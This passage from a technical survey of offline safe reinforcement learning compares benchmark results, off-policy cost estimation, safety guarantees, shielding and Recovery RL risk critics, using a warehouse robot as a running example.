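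QPT and MoViL can be compared more directly. Hu and colleagues and *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* both state a limit of 10, with three training runs and 20 test episodes per run, and they share the 17 Bullet and MetaDrive tasks. They also share four older methods, which makes it possible to check whether their measurements agree. Each cell gives the average reward and cost:

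| Method | Bullet, QPT paper | Bullet, MoViL paper | MetaDrive, QPT paper | MetaDrive, MoViL paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPT | 0.62 / 0.60 | – | 0.71 / 0.84 | – |
| MoViL | – | 0.56 / 0.04 | – | 0.58 / 0.03 |
| FISOR | 0.42 / 0.14 | 0.43 / 0.17 | 0.49 / 0.20 | 0.40 / 0.38 |
| CDT | 0.61 / 0.95 | 0.73 / 1.41 | 0.42 / 0.57 | 0.44 / 1.18 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.60 / 1.54 | 0.57 / 1.71 | 0.29 / 0.64 | 0.64 / 4.37 |
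| CPQ | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.33 / 3.10 | −0.05 / 0.10 | −0.06 / 0.12 |

QPT earned more reward and used most of the cost allowance, while MoViL had almost no cost. An owner who accepts ten light contacts per run might prefer QPT, and one who wants none would prefer MoViL. The difference in reward is uncertain, though, because QPT leads by only 0.06 on the Bullet tasks and CDT's reward differs by twice as much between the two papers. CDT also passes on average in both simulators in one paper and fails in both in the other.

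Some of the disagreement may come from copied numbers. On BallRun, CPQ has a normalized cost (the cost divided by the limit) of 0.00 in the QPT paper and 13.67 in the MoViL paper. With a limit of 10, 13.67 would mean a cost of about 137 per episode, but no recorded BallRun episode had a cost above 80. Keswani and colleagues report the same reward and normalized cost for a limit of 5, which would mean a more plausible cost of about 68. Four more of CPQ's eight Bullet results are identical in their paper and the MoViL paper. The MoViL paper's figures for CPQ therefore probably include results for the stricter limit.

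The QPT paper has a similar problem. Its scores for CPQ, BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE on all four button tasks equal the 2024 averages over cost limits of 20, 40 and 80, although Hu and colleagues state a limit of 10 and say they ran these older methods themselves. Keswani and colleagues report a cost of 40.06 for CPQ on CarButton1, with a standard deviation of 5.71. The 2024 table has the same standard deviation but a mean of 9.66. Such errors make comparisons between new and old methods unreliable.

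Keswani and colleagues report results for FOCAL and FISOR under the same cost limits, 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks (0.47 against 0.33) and on the Bullet tasks (0.54 against 0.39), and both methods stayed well within the limits on these tasks. On the driving tasks, they earned about the same reward, but FOCAL's average cost was 70% of the limit, compared with 25% for FISOR.

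FISOR stayed within the limit on all 26 tasks in that comparison, but the selection favours FISOR because it leaves out all the point-robot tasks and the Safety-Gymnasium circle tasks. On the full set of 38 tasks, Hu and colleagues found that FISOR broke the limit on five, and its cost on PointCircle1 was 12.8 times the limit. Bai and colleagues report a similar figure for PointCircle1, 14.93, averaged over three limits.

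In the QPT paper, BC-Safe met the limit on 37 of 38 tasks. It earned less reward than QPT, a more complex method, in every simulator. The gap was only 0.04 on the Bullet tasks, but on the driving tasks QPT earned about twice as much (0.71 against 0.36). In the 2024 results, BC-Safe met the limit on only 31 tasks. Since the method is the same, part of the apparent progress since then may come from different limits and settings rather than from better algorithms.

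*DexDICE* (2026) tests a harder problem, in which the method trains without recorded rewards or costs. It learns from the full set of episodes plus ten examples of good performance and ten of safe behaviour. Its average cost was within the limit in all three simulators, but it exceeded the limit on seven of the 38 tasks. Its scores aren't comparable with the others because the researchers rebuilt the logs for this problem.

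### What a passing score can hide

Averages can also hide failures within a single task. Suppose a method is trained three times, and the resulting policies have costs of 0.2, 0.2 and 2.5 times the limit. The average is 0.97, so the method passes, but a warehouse owner who installs one of the three policies has a one-in-three chance of getting the one that exceeds the limit. Averaging over tasks can hide failures too. In the 2024 results, BC-Safe's cost averaged 0.58 times the limit across the driving tasks but was 3.25 times the limit on one of them, hardsparse.

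Twenty test episodes may also miss rare accidents. Suppose each episode has a 1 in 20 chance of ending in a pile-up with a cost of 300, and has a cost of zero otherwise. The policy's true average cost is 15, which is over a limit of 10. But there is a 36 per cent chance that 20 test episodes include no pile-up, and the policy's measured cost would then be zero.

Some papers report more than the average cost. *OSIL* also reports the conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst episodes. For the policy with the pile-ups, the worst tenth of episodes has an average cost of 150, 15 times the limit. Haroon and Fleming train each of their main configurations five times and give confidence intervals, so a reader can see when a policy that passes on average might well exceed the limit. The standard criterion is still the average cost per episode, even for methods designed to prevent every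 violation.

The cost limits also vary between papers. Chemingui and colleagues use 5 on the Bullet tasks, while Haroon and Fleming use 20 or 25. Dividing an average cost of 15 by the limit gives a score of 3 under a limit of 5 and 0.75 under a limit of 20, so the same policy fails in one paper and passes in another. Su and colleagues keep the original design of three limits per task. Xue and colleagues set the limit to zero when training methods that need one, but count an average cost of up to 10 as safe.

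### Choosing settings by running the policy

Every method has settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty. Liu and colleagues chose them by running the trained policies in the simulator. They first tuned each method without a cost limit, then set a limit of 40 and searched for the safety settings that gave the best overall performance. They explain that they wanted to measure each method at its best, and that tuning without a simulator is still an open research problem. The warehouse owner has only the log and so must tune without a simulator.

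Choosing a configuration by its test results can also make a method look safer than it is. Suppose ten configurations all have a true average cost of 12, the limit is 10, and random variation gives each measurement a 25 per cent chance of falling below the limit. If the measurements are independent, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one configuration passes, and the paper can report that one.

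Hu and colleagues chose the QPT configurations with the highest reward among those that kept cost within the limit. As one would expect from this selection, QPT's cost is between 90 and 99 per cent of the limit on 13 of the 38 tasks. If the researchers tested those policies again, some would probably exceed the limit. MoViL's results are less vulnerable because its cost is at most 11 per cent of the limit on every task.

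Some researchers also choose when to stop training by running the policy. Brahmanage and Kumar criticise an earlier paper for testing its policy every 20,000 steps over a million training steps and reporting the best of the 50 results. They use the final policy instead, as the DSRL researchers did. This removes one source of bias, but the settings may still depend on earlier test runs. A fully offline comparison would have to make every choice from the log, including when to stop training.

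### Evidence from real logs

The DSRL logs all come from simulators. The randomness deliberately added to the robot policies makes the logs easier to learn from, because they show what happens when the robot departs slightly from its usual action. A warehouse driver has no reason to add such variation. The simulators also record every cost correctly unless a researcher falsifies it, and they test the finished policy under the same rules that produced the log. But in a warehouse, the shelves may move or the brakes may wear after the recording ends.

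Liu and colleagues acknowledge that three simulators are a narrow base and call for tests with real data. A few examples exist outside the benchmark. Brahmanage and Kumar used ship tracks from the Singapore Strait, and Keswani and colleagues cite DeepThermal, a 2022 system that uses offline reinforcement learning to optimise combustion in thermal power plants. Neither example covers most of the methods in the tables above, so it is unknown whether the methods' ranking would hold on real logs.

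## Can a policy's safety be checked before it runs?

A warehouse owner who has trained a policy but can't safely try it out has to estimate its cost from the log. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation because other policies produced the data.

### Estimating cost from the log

Fitted Q evaluation, which Constrained Batch Policy Learning uses to set the weight of its cost penalty, holds the finished policy fixed and trains a new cost critic for it. The critic's average value at the start of an episode estimates the policy's cost. Because the policy no longer changes, it can't learn to exploit the new critic's errors. But if the policy takes turn C, which isn't in the log, the critic may still estimate a cost of 5 when the true cost is 20.

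*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relates the critic's error to coverage. Its error bound grows with the square root of the largest ratio between how often the new policy visits a state-action pair and how often the behaviour policy does. If a crowded aisle takes up 10 per cent of the log but 40 per cent of the new policy's time, the ratio is 4 and the bound doubles. The proof limits the critic's largest error by an average error, which isn't valid in general because a critic can be accurate on average and badly wrong in one rare state. The argument does work for the average error over the states that the new policy visits, which is enough for estimating that policy's total cost.

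Importance weighting doesn't need a critic. It averages the recorded costs of $n$ runs, giving more weight to runs that the new policy would be more likely to produce:

$$\hat C(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\pi_\beta(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}\Big)\sum_t c_t^i.$$

Suppose each run has 20 corners, the recorded runs took each corner fast or slowly with equal chance, and the new policy always takes corners fast. The ratio of the new policy's probability to the recorded one is 2 for a fast turn and 0 for a slow one. A run's weight is the product of its ratios, so a run with 20 fast turns has a weight of $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, and every other run has a weight of zero. A log of 1,000 runs has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no run with 20 fast turns, in which case the estimated cost is zero and the fast policy looks safe. If the log contains one such run, with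 a cost of 12, the estimate is about 12,600.

These estimates would average out to the true cost over many possible logs, but the owner has only one. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) explains that the variance of the weights can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Even small departures from the log compound, so a ratio of 1.1 at each of 200 steps gives a weight of about 190 million.

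Importance weighting also misses the cost of actions that never occur in the log. If a policy takes turn A half the time and turn C the other half, its expected cost at the corner is 14, but the estimate averages only 4 because no recorded run takes turn C. Computing the ratios requires the behaviour policy's probabilities, which the owner usually has to estimate from the same log.

One refinement weights each step's cost by only the ratios up to that step. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) replaces the product of ratios with a single ratio of how often the two policies visit each state, as CORSDICE's visit weights do. This stops the weights from multiplying over the episode, but the visit ratio is hard to estimate without knowing the transition probabilities. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill,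 2019) showed that neither change is guaranteed to reduce variance in finite-length episodes.

### What a guarantee requires

Turning an estimate of a policy's safety into a guarantee requires an upper bound on the estimate's error and a stated probability that the bound holds. The dataset also has to cover the states the policy will visit and the actions it will take there, because more data on other states and actions can't reduce the error for these.

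Some safety checks lack one of these elements. *Don't Trade Off Safety* uses an upper bound over several critics but doesn't state the probability that the bound holds. The safety theorem of Su and colleagues includes a probability, but it assumes that the cost predictions are accurate, which is what the owner would want to establish.

Guarantees also differ in how many policies the dataset must cover. Constrained Batch Policy Learning needs coverage of every policy it might consider, because it updates the Lagrange multiplier on the cost constraint by estimating the cost of each intermediate policy, including policies that the dataset covers poorly. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that this would mean collecting data from every dangerous state and action.

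Wei and colleagues conjectured that methods which alternate between updating a policy and a Lagrange multiplier can't avoid this requirement. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, present such a method, PDOCRL, which needs the data to cover only one optimal policy. It optimises weights on the recorded steps along with the policy and the multiplier, so it doesn't need an accurate cost estimate for every intermediate policy. This is evidence against the conjecture, although the proof assumes that the chosen family of critics can represent the values of every policy. The amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as much data.

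### Staying as safe as a reference policy

Weighted Safe Actor-Critic (WSAC), the method of Wei and colleagues, compares the new policy with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as the behaviour policy or a controller already in use. It trains the policy to maximise

$$Q_r(s,a)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;Q_c(s,a)-Q_c(s,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. If the reference policy has a future cost of 8, an action with a cost of 7 has no penalty and one with a cost of 12 has a penalty of $4\lambda$.

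The critics are deliberately pessimistic. Many cost critics fit the log about equally well, and training favours one that gives the new policy a high estimated cost compared with the recorded actions. For turn C, almost any value is consistent with the log, so training can choose a high one. The reward critic errs towards low estimates of the new policy's reward.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the finished policy satisfies

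$$J_c(\pi)\le J_c(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\varepsilon_{\text{data}}+\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\lambda},$$

where $J_c$ is the discounted average cost per step. The data error $\varepsilon_{\text{data}}$ shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded steps if the critics can represent the true values, and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the error from imperfect optimisation. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=1{,}000$, the last term is 0.1 per step, or 20 contacts over 200 steps. A larger $\lambda$ reduces this term, but it also magnifies the penalty, so the optimisation may need more rounds to reach the same accuracy.

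The theorem assumes a finite set of actions, independently sampled steps and a log that covers the reference policy. Consecutive steps of a robot's run aren't independent, since each state leads to the next. The guarantee is also relative to the reference policy, so it is little help if that reference is the behaviour policy and the behaviour policy breaks the limit. The owner then needs a safe reference policy that the log covers, such as one that always turns slowly.

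Wei and colleagues tested a neural-network version on four benchmark tasks. Its costs were 27 to 67 per cent of the limit, and none of the six comparison methods met the limit on all four tasks. But its reward scores on the two navigation tasks were only 0.13 and 0.07. The theorem doesn't apply to this version, which uses continuous actions and improves the policy by ordinary gradient steps.

### Safety first, reward second

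LexiSafe trains one policy network in two phases. It first favours recorded actions with low estimated cost, then continues training for reward with a Lagrange multiplier on cost. Yang and colleagues state that, with probability at least $1-\varrho$, the cost of the policy from the first phase exceeds the limit by at most a constant times

$$\frac{c_{\max}\sqrt{\mathcal C}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{dL\log d+\log(1/\varrho)}{N}}.$$

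Here $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a step, $\mathcal C$ is the coverage ratio, $d$ and $L$ are the numbers of network parameters and layers, and $N$ is the number of recorded steps. Unlike most such theorems, this one covers neural networks explicitly, but the result is too loose to use. For example, even if the unknown constant is 1, the permitted excess is about 31,000 with perfect coverage, a largest step cost of 1, a million steps, a three-layer network with 20,000 parameters, and the discount factor of 0.995 used in the paper's experiments. No policy can have a discounted cost above 200 under these assumptions.

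The theorem doesn't bound the cost of the second-phase policy, which is the one the robot would run. The multiplier is meant to keep the cost down in this phase, but Yang and colleagues suggest updating it with a cost computed from a random batch of the log, which reflects how the recorded policies drove. They acknowledge that the theorem's bound may be loose and that coverage is hard to check.

In the main experiment, LexiSafe's average cost was within the limit on all 12 tasks. Another version handles several costs in order of priority. On a driving task with separate costs for crashes and speeding, it met both limits regardless of which cost was ranked first. Implicit Q-learning with the costs subtracted from the reward didn't produce satisfactory policies, even when a crash counted 5,000 times as much as speeding.

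### Blocking actions that may be unsafe

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), uses the log to decide which actions a policy may take. The method, shielded safe policy improvement, counts how often each action led from one state to another. It then puts an interval around each estimated transition probability, with a margin of

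$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of times the log contains the action in that state, and $\delta_T$ is the permitted chance of error for one transition. The method divides a total error chance of 10 per cent among all the transitions.

Suppose the warehouse model has 768 possible transitions, and a certain turn led to a collision in 5 of 100 recorded attempts. The margin is 0.22, so the collision probability could be as high as 0.27. If the owner tolerates a risk of 0.2, the method blocks the turn. With 50 collisions in 1,000 attempts, the margin falls to 0.07 and the method allows the turn.

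For longer routes, the method works backwards from the goal and the unsafe states to find the probability of reaching the goal safely under the worst transition probabilities that fit the intervals. The allowed actions form the shield. With at least 90 per cent confidence, the robot can still reach the goal within the tolerated risk after taking any of them. The method requires the owner to know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and every state to have at least one allowed action.

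The check assumes the safest possible choices after the present action, so it can allow every action of a policy whose total risk exceeds the tolerance. Suppose a robot's route has five corners. At each corner, a fast turn causes a collision 10 per cent of the time and a slow turn never does. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, every fast turn passes the check because the robot could take the remaining corners slowly. A policy that takes all five corners fast therefore uses only allowed actions, but its collision risk is 41 per cent.

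The shield works with methods that improve on a baseline policy. One of these, SPIBB, copies the baseline's action probabilities where the log has too few examples, and otherwise moves probability to the action with the highest estimated reward. Copying an unsafe baseline is unsafe, so Galesloot and colleagues first remove the blocked actions from the baseline and divide their probability equally among the allowed ones.

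The experiments compared SPIBB and a second improvement method with and without the shield, repeating each test 1,000 times. Three of the four problems had only 26, 50 and 64 states, while the fourth, a maze with two moving ghosts, had about 118,000. The shield helped most with small datasets and tended to make little difference with large ones. In the maze, the average of the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size.

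The researchers judged safety from the reward, which was negative only in unsafe states. A negative average therefore means that a policy sometimes enters unsafe states, but a policy with a positive average may enter them too. Shielded policies averaged above zero on three problems and slightly below zero on the 50-state problem when the logs were small.

### Guarantees with neural networks and continuous actions

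A robot with continuous speed and steering almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the shield would have no useful counts. The owner could divide the states into cells, but the guarantee would then apply only to this simplified model. Coverage ratios also fail if a policy outputs one exact command in each state, because the log almost never contains that command and the ratio is infinite. Unlogged actions cause the same difficulty for CPQ's cost theorem.

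A statistical test on a random sample of episodes avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on how the robot chose its actions. Haroon and Fleming use such a test in Certified Safety Curation. A labeller first compares pairs of short clips and picks the safer one in each. A network learns from these choices to score states, and each episode's score is the average over its states. The labeller then judges whether each of 200 randomly chosen episodes exceeded the cost limit. In the experiments, the benchmark's recorded costs stood in for the labeller.

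The method starts with the 15 per cent of episodes that have the highest scores and tests whether more than a quarter of them could be unsafe. If the log has 1,000 episodes, this selection has 150, and about 30 of them will have labels. If 38 of the 150 were unsafe, just over a quarter, the chance of finding at most four unsafe episodes among 30 labelled at random would be 6.8 per cent. This is below the permitted error of 10 per cent, so the selection passes with four unsafe labels. It fails with five, because the chance of finding at most five is 16 per cent. After each pass, the method tests a larger selection, and it keeps the last one that passed. If even the smallest selection fails, the method returns a cautious selection without a certificate. The final policy clones the selected episodes.

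This calculation is exact for any scoring network, and a bad network only makes certificates rarer. The procedure has at most a 10 per cent chance of issuing a wrong certificate, but the share of issued certificates that are wrong can be higher. Haroon and Fleming repeated the random labelling thousands of times. On PointGoal1, the procedure issued a certificate in 65 per cent of the draws, and 7 per cent of those certificates were wrong. On Ant, it issued one in fewer than 1 per cent of the draws, and all of those certificates were wrong.

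The certificate limits the share of unsafe episodes in the training data, not the cost of the policy. On Swimmer, 14.5 per cent of the selected episodes were unsafe, well below a quarter, but the policy cloned from them had an average cost of 59 against a limit of 20. A policy can also meet the cost limit without a certificate. The procedure issued certificates on only four of the 15 main tasks, but its policies met the limit on 12.

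A policy's safety also depends on how it uses the data. When the researchers trained the Constrained Decision Transformer on certified selections from those four tasks, all 36 runs were safe. When the selections could contain up to 40 per cent unsafe episodes, it broke the limit on at least one selection from every navigation task, while clones were safe on 22 of 24 selections overall. Haroon and Fleming explain that cloning averages over the episodes, whereas a model built to achieve high returns favours the unsafe ones.

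They offer two ways to connect the data to the policy. One is a bound,

$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi_S)+2T^2c_{\max}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\pi_S$ is the policy that the selected data represents, $T$ is the number of steps and $\epsilon$ is the average imitation error. With 1,000 steps, a largest step cost of 1 and an error of only 0.001, the last term is 2,000, twice the highest cost an episode can have. The researchers call the bound far too loose for practical use.

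The other way to check a policy is to run it. Haroon and Fleming ran each trained policy for 2,000 new episodes and computed a 90 per cent upper confidence bound on its expected cost. The bound was within the limit for all five training runs on ten of the 15 tasks. This test works for any network and for continuous actions, but it requires the trial runs that the warehouse owner wanted to avoid. On PointCircle1, where the limit is 25, two of the five policies had average costs of 59 and 28, while the other three had costs between 5 and 7. Across all tasks, the size of the selection and its share of unsafe episodes each explained only about a tenth of the variation in cost between training runs, so an owner could not have used these figures to identify the two unsafe policies before running them.

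## What happens when a risk critic trained offline controls a recovery policy?

If the owner can't establish from the log that a policy is safe, they can have each action checked just before the robot takes it. Thananjeyan and colleagues' Recovery RL checks actions with a risk critic. The critic trains on examples of danger from the log before the robot starts learning its task by trial and error in the real environment.

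### Two policies and a threshold

Recovery RL trains a task policy to maximize reward, with no safety term in its objective, and a recovery policy only to minimize estimated risk. The risk critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation, using its own discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$. Its updates use the next action chosen by the two policies together, so its estimate for an action assumes that the recovery policy can still take over later.

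At each step the task policy proposes an action $a_{\text{task}}$, and the robot executes

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}}&\text{if }Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a_{\text{task}})\le\varepsilon,\\a_{\text{rec}}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the threshold $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. In the hall, the task policy proposes a gentle turn, the critic returns 0.1, and the robot makes the turn. Near the corner, the task policy proposes full throttle and the critic returns 0.6, so the recovery policy takes over and brakes. The task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action that the critic scores at 0.3 or less. The rule doesn't check the recovery action, so the robot brakes even if braking has an estimated risk of 0.4.

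The threshold and the discount factor determine how early the recovery policy takes over. A collision that is certain to happen in $k$ steps has a risk value of $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.8$, that is 0.33 at five steps and 0.26 at six, so a threshold of 0.3 gives five steps' warning. Thananjeyan and colleagues used these two settings on one navigation task, and their settings for the other tasks gave between two and eight steps. A heavy robot that needs ten steps to stop would require a higher discount factor or a lower threshold. But when they raised the discount factor too far, high risk values spread over so much of the map that the critic could hardly distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

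The critic comes from SQRL, the method in *Learning to be Safe* (2020). SQRL trains the critic on one task, then uses it to filter actions while the policy learns another. When the critic rejects an action, SQRL samples another from the task policy until one passes, rather than switching to a recovery policy. A four-legged robot trained this way fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning to walk faster, and about three times as often when trained without the critic.

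### Which action to record

When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, the robot carries out a different action from the one proposed, and Recovery RL records both. The task policy's training data pairs the proposed full-throttle turn with what happened next, which is that the robot slowed down and made little progress. The task policy can then learn that proposing full throttle near the corner earns little reward. The risk critic's data contains the braking that the robot did, because otherwise the critic would learn that full throttle is harmless.

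In Thananjeyan and colleagues' block task, where a robot arm must lift one block without toppling the others, the task policy rarely succeeded without this relabelling. However, a task policy trained on relabelled data has only learned to act with the recovery policy active, so switching the recovery policy off after training is unsafe.

Relabelling suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from data that another policy produced. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeExplorer* that it biases on-policy algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which assume that the policy under training chose every action. Their method leaves recovery steps out of the task policy's update but still counts their rewards. In simulation, it had 21 to 255 times fewer falls during training than plain PPO. These figures exclude any falls while training the recovery controller, which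 the researchers assumed was already available. The method switched to recovery based on a safe region that the designers specified and enlarged during training, rather than on a risk critic.

### A log of ways to fail

Ordinary operating records may contain few violations, or many of the same kind. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore staged violations using steered agents and noisy controls. The resulting logs had between 6,000 and 20,000 steps. Violations made up 363 of 20,000 steps on the block task, compared with 3,466 of 20,000 in a maze the agent saw through a camera.

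A log of staged failures contains little information about how to do the task, so for the block tasks the researchers added 1,000 steps of successful lifting to start training the task policy's reward critic.

Staging failures causes real violations. The log for the physical robot contained 649 steps with violations, and the published violation counts leave these out because they cover only the later training. A warehouse owner could limit the damage by staging collisions at low speed with empty boxes, but the critic would then have to extrapolate to fast collisions with full shelves.

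### What the experiments found

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on four simulated navigation tasks and two simulated block tasks, with ten training runs each. They compared it with six other methods. Four of these also used a risk critic, and they gave all four the same pretrained one. Those four methods used the critic to train or filter a single policy, so the comparison mainly tests the value of a separate recovery policy.

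The researchers added 1 to both the number of successes and the number of violations, then divided the first by the second. By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method. The ratio strongly favours caution. Fifty successes without a violation score 51, slightly more than the 50.5 for a hundred successes with one violation. This does not change the ranking on the main block task, because the best version of Recovery RL had both the most successes and the fewest violations.

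That version planned its recovery actions using a learned model of how the arm and blocks move. A simpler recovery policy, trained directly to lower the critic's value, did much worse on both block tasks. The researchers suggest that planning compensates for errors in the critic. Some of the advantage on these tasks may therefore come from the planner rather than dividing the work between two policies.

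The Recovery RL paper also tests the simpler version on a surgical research robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles, using only camera images. Over three runs, Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method, but this test included only two other methods.

Further tests on the main block task changed one part at a time. Performance was much worse without offline pretraining of the critic and the recovery policy, but fell much less when they were pretrained and then not updated during online training. The offline log evidently supplied most of what they needed on this task. Performance was good with 1,000 recorded steps and clearly worse with fewer. Those 1,000 steps would contain only about 18 violations if the share of violations was the same as in the full log.

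However, the block task favoured a fixed critic, because the log came from an arm reaching for the same block that the task policy had to lift. If a warehouse robot met dangers unlike those in its log, the online updates could matter more.

### Violations despite the recovery policy

In most of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The shares varied widely:

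| Task | Simple recovery policy | Planned recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 95% | 98% |
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 72% | 58% |
| Blocks with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Physical robot | 0% | not tested |

If most violations occur while the recovery policy is in control, the critic usually detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the critic could be used to alert a human supervisor instead. But the results would look the same if the critic detected danger only one step before a violation, too late for a supervisor to help. The researchers count such late detections as failures of the recovery policy.

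On the physical robot, every violation happened while the recovery policy was not in control, so the critic had failed to detect the danger each time. A better recovery policy would not have directly prevented any of these violations. The robot used camera images, which may have made danger harder to recognise.

### From the log to the live robot

*MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) points out that a pretrained risk critic initially reflects the policy that collected the data. Online, it has to estimate risk for a different policy. Suppose the staged runs in the log drove straight at a shelf. Three steps before the collision, with $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.8$, the correct value for those runs is $0.8^3\approx0.51$. The recovery policy would take over at that point even if the task policy was about to brake.

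Luo and colleagues consider this pessimism useful because it prevents violations early on and fades as the critic trains on new driving. The critic can also underestimate risk. If every staged collision in the log was slow and head-on, the critic may return a low value for clipping a shelf sideways at speed.

New data corrects underestimates of risk more readily than overestimates. If the critic underestimates the risk of a fast turn, the robot makes the turn and the outcome enters the training data. If it overestimates the risk, the recovery policy blocks the turn, so the robot never collects the data that would show it was safe. Repeated updates on old data can still lower the estimate, because they use the next actions that the current policies would choose, but only for actions similar to recorded ones.

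A second difficulty is that recovery takes the robot into states that the log may lack. Runs in which the robot was steered at a shelf include the approach, but not hard braking or backing away at the last moment. The recovery policy picks the action with the lowest estimated risk, so it tends to pick actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Those actions then lead to more states that are missing from the critic's training data.

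Even a well-trained recovery controller can fail near the limits of what the robot can do. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Daneshmand and colleagues found that 8.7 per cent of interventions ended in a fall. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one fall in ten interventions would be about 60 per cent.

A missed danger is even worse, because it never triggers the recovery policy. If the critic returns 0.1 for a turn whose true risk is 0.6, the robot makes the turn. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two risk critics and use the higher estimate, which helps if only one underestimates the risk. But both learn from the same log, so both may underestimate the same risk. Recovery RL has no explicit guard against extrapolation error, and the researchers left ideas from offline reinforcement learning for future work.

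### Learning from several environments

A warehouse owner may have plenty of accident records from robots with different brakes, tyres or loads. Hitting a shelf is a violation in all of these records, but the actions that lead to a collision differ between robots. A robot with good brakes may need one metre to stop, while one with worn brakes may need two. A critic trained on records from both without information about the brakes would tend towards a compromise that is wrong for each.

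MESA, the method of Luo and colleagues, instead prepares the critic to adapt. For each environment $i$, training takes one trial step from the critic's present parameters $\psi$,

$$\psi_i'=\psi-\alpha\nabla_\psi L_i(\psi),$$

where $L_i$ is the critic's error on that environment's log and $\alpha$ is the step size. It then changes $\psi$ to make the errors $L_i(\psi_i')$ small after the trial steps. The resulting critic need not be accurate for any one robot, but a few steps of training on a new robot's log can make it so. After this adaptation, MESA runs Recovery RL and keeps updating the critic online.

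Luo and colleagues tested MESA on five simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The new environment's log was 10 to 100 times smaller than each training log. MESA reduced violations in new environments by up to half compared with earlier methods, without loss of task performance. The gains were clearest on two walking robots with disabled joints. In the navigation tasks, MESA did only slightly better than a critic trained on all the logs together. The researchers suggest that safe behaviour changed little between those environments, so there was less to adapt to.

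MESA still needs violations from the new environment. For the two-legged HalfCheetah robot, the adaptation log had 40,000 steps, including 2,400 violations. Performance was similar with a quarter of that log, but declined with an eighth or less. A quarter would still contain about 600 violations if it had the same proportion as the full log. The smallest navigation log had about 100 steps, including 15 violations, and a warehouse could stage that many more easily.

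In another test on HalfCheetah, joints lost only part of their power, although the training logs covered only complete failures. MESA again had fewer violations than the critic trained on all logs together. Both kinds of failure involved joints losing power, so the test provides little evidence about new kinds of danger.

### Raising the estimated risk

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deal with missed dangers by making the critic overestimate risk. They add this term to its training error:

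$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\big]\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ contains the recorded actions. Minimising it raises the estimated risk of the current policy's actions relative to the recorded ones. If the policy proposes a full-throttle turn that the data lacks, its estimate rises without the robot having to crash first.

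The method has no recovery policy. If an action's estimated risk is above a threshold, the program redraws it, up to 100 times, and takes the action with the lowest estimate if none passes. The threshold is

$$\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat f),$$

where $\chi$ is the permitted failure rate per episode and $\hat f$ is the rate in the previous round of training. With the researchers' settings of $\gamma=0.99$ and $\chi=0.03$, the threshold is never above 0.0003. After any round with more than 3 per cent failures it is negative, so no action can pass and the choice depends entirely on which estimate is lowest. Redrawing also can't help if the policy is so sure of the fast turn that all 100 draws are fast turns.

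On five simulated tasks, Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method had up to 50 per cent fewer failures than earlier methods. The main experiments trained the critic online, although its data can start with an offline log. Quite a few failures occurred early in training even when the permitted rate was zero, and they attribute these mainly to errors in the new critic.

### Predicting the current policy's next steps

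*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) addresses the change of policy by training a world model, a network that predicts the next state and any violation. The model is used to simulate the task policy for the next few steps, and if the predicted discounted violations exceed a threshold, a recovery policy acts instead. The world model stays fixed during online training, but the simulation always uses the latest task policy, so the risk estimate can change with the policy without any new failures.

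The researchers also collected data with later training in mind. In simulation, they added noise to the pretrained task policy and recorded the runs that failed, because exploration online would cause similar failures. They separately recorded escapes from near-failures for the recovery policy, so its training data included states missing from a log of deliberate crashes. For each task on a physical robot arm, a person needed 30 to 60 minutes to record the failures, the escapes and the ordinary task.

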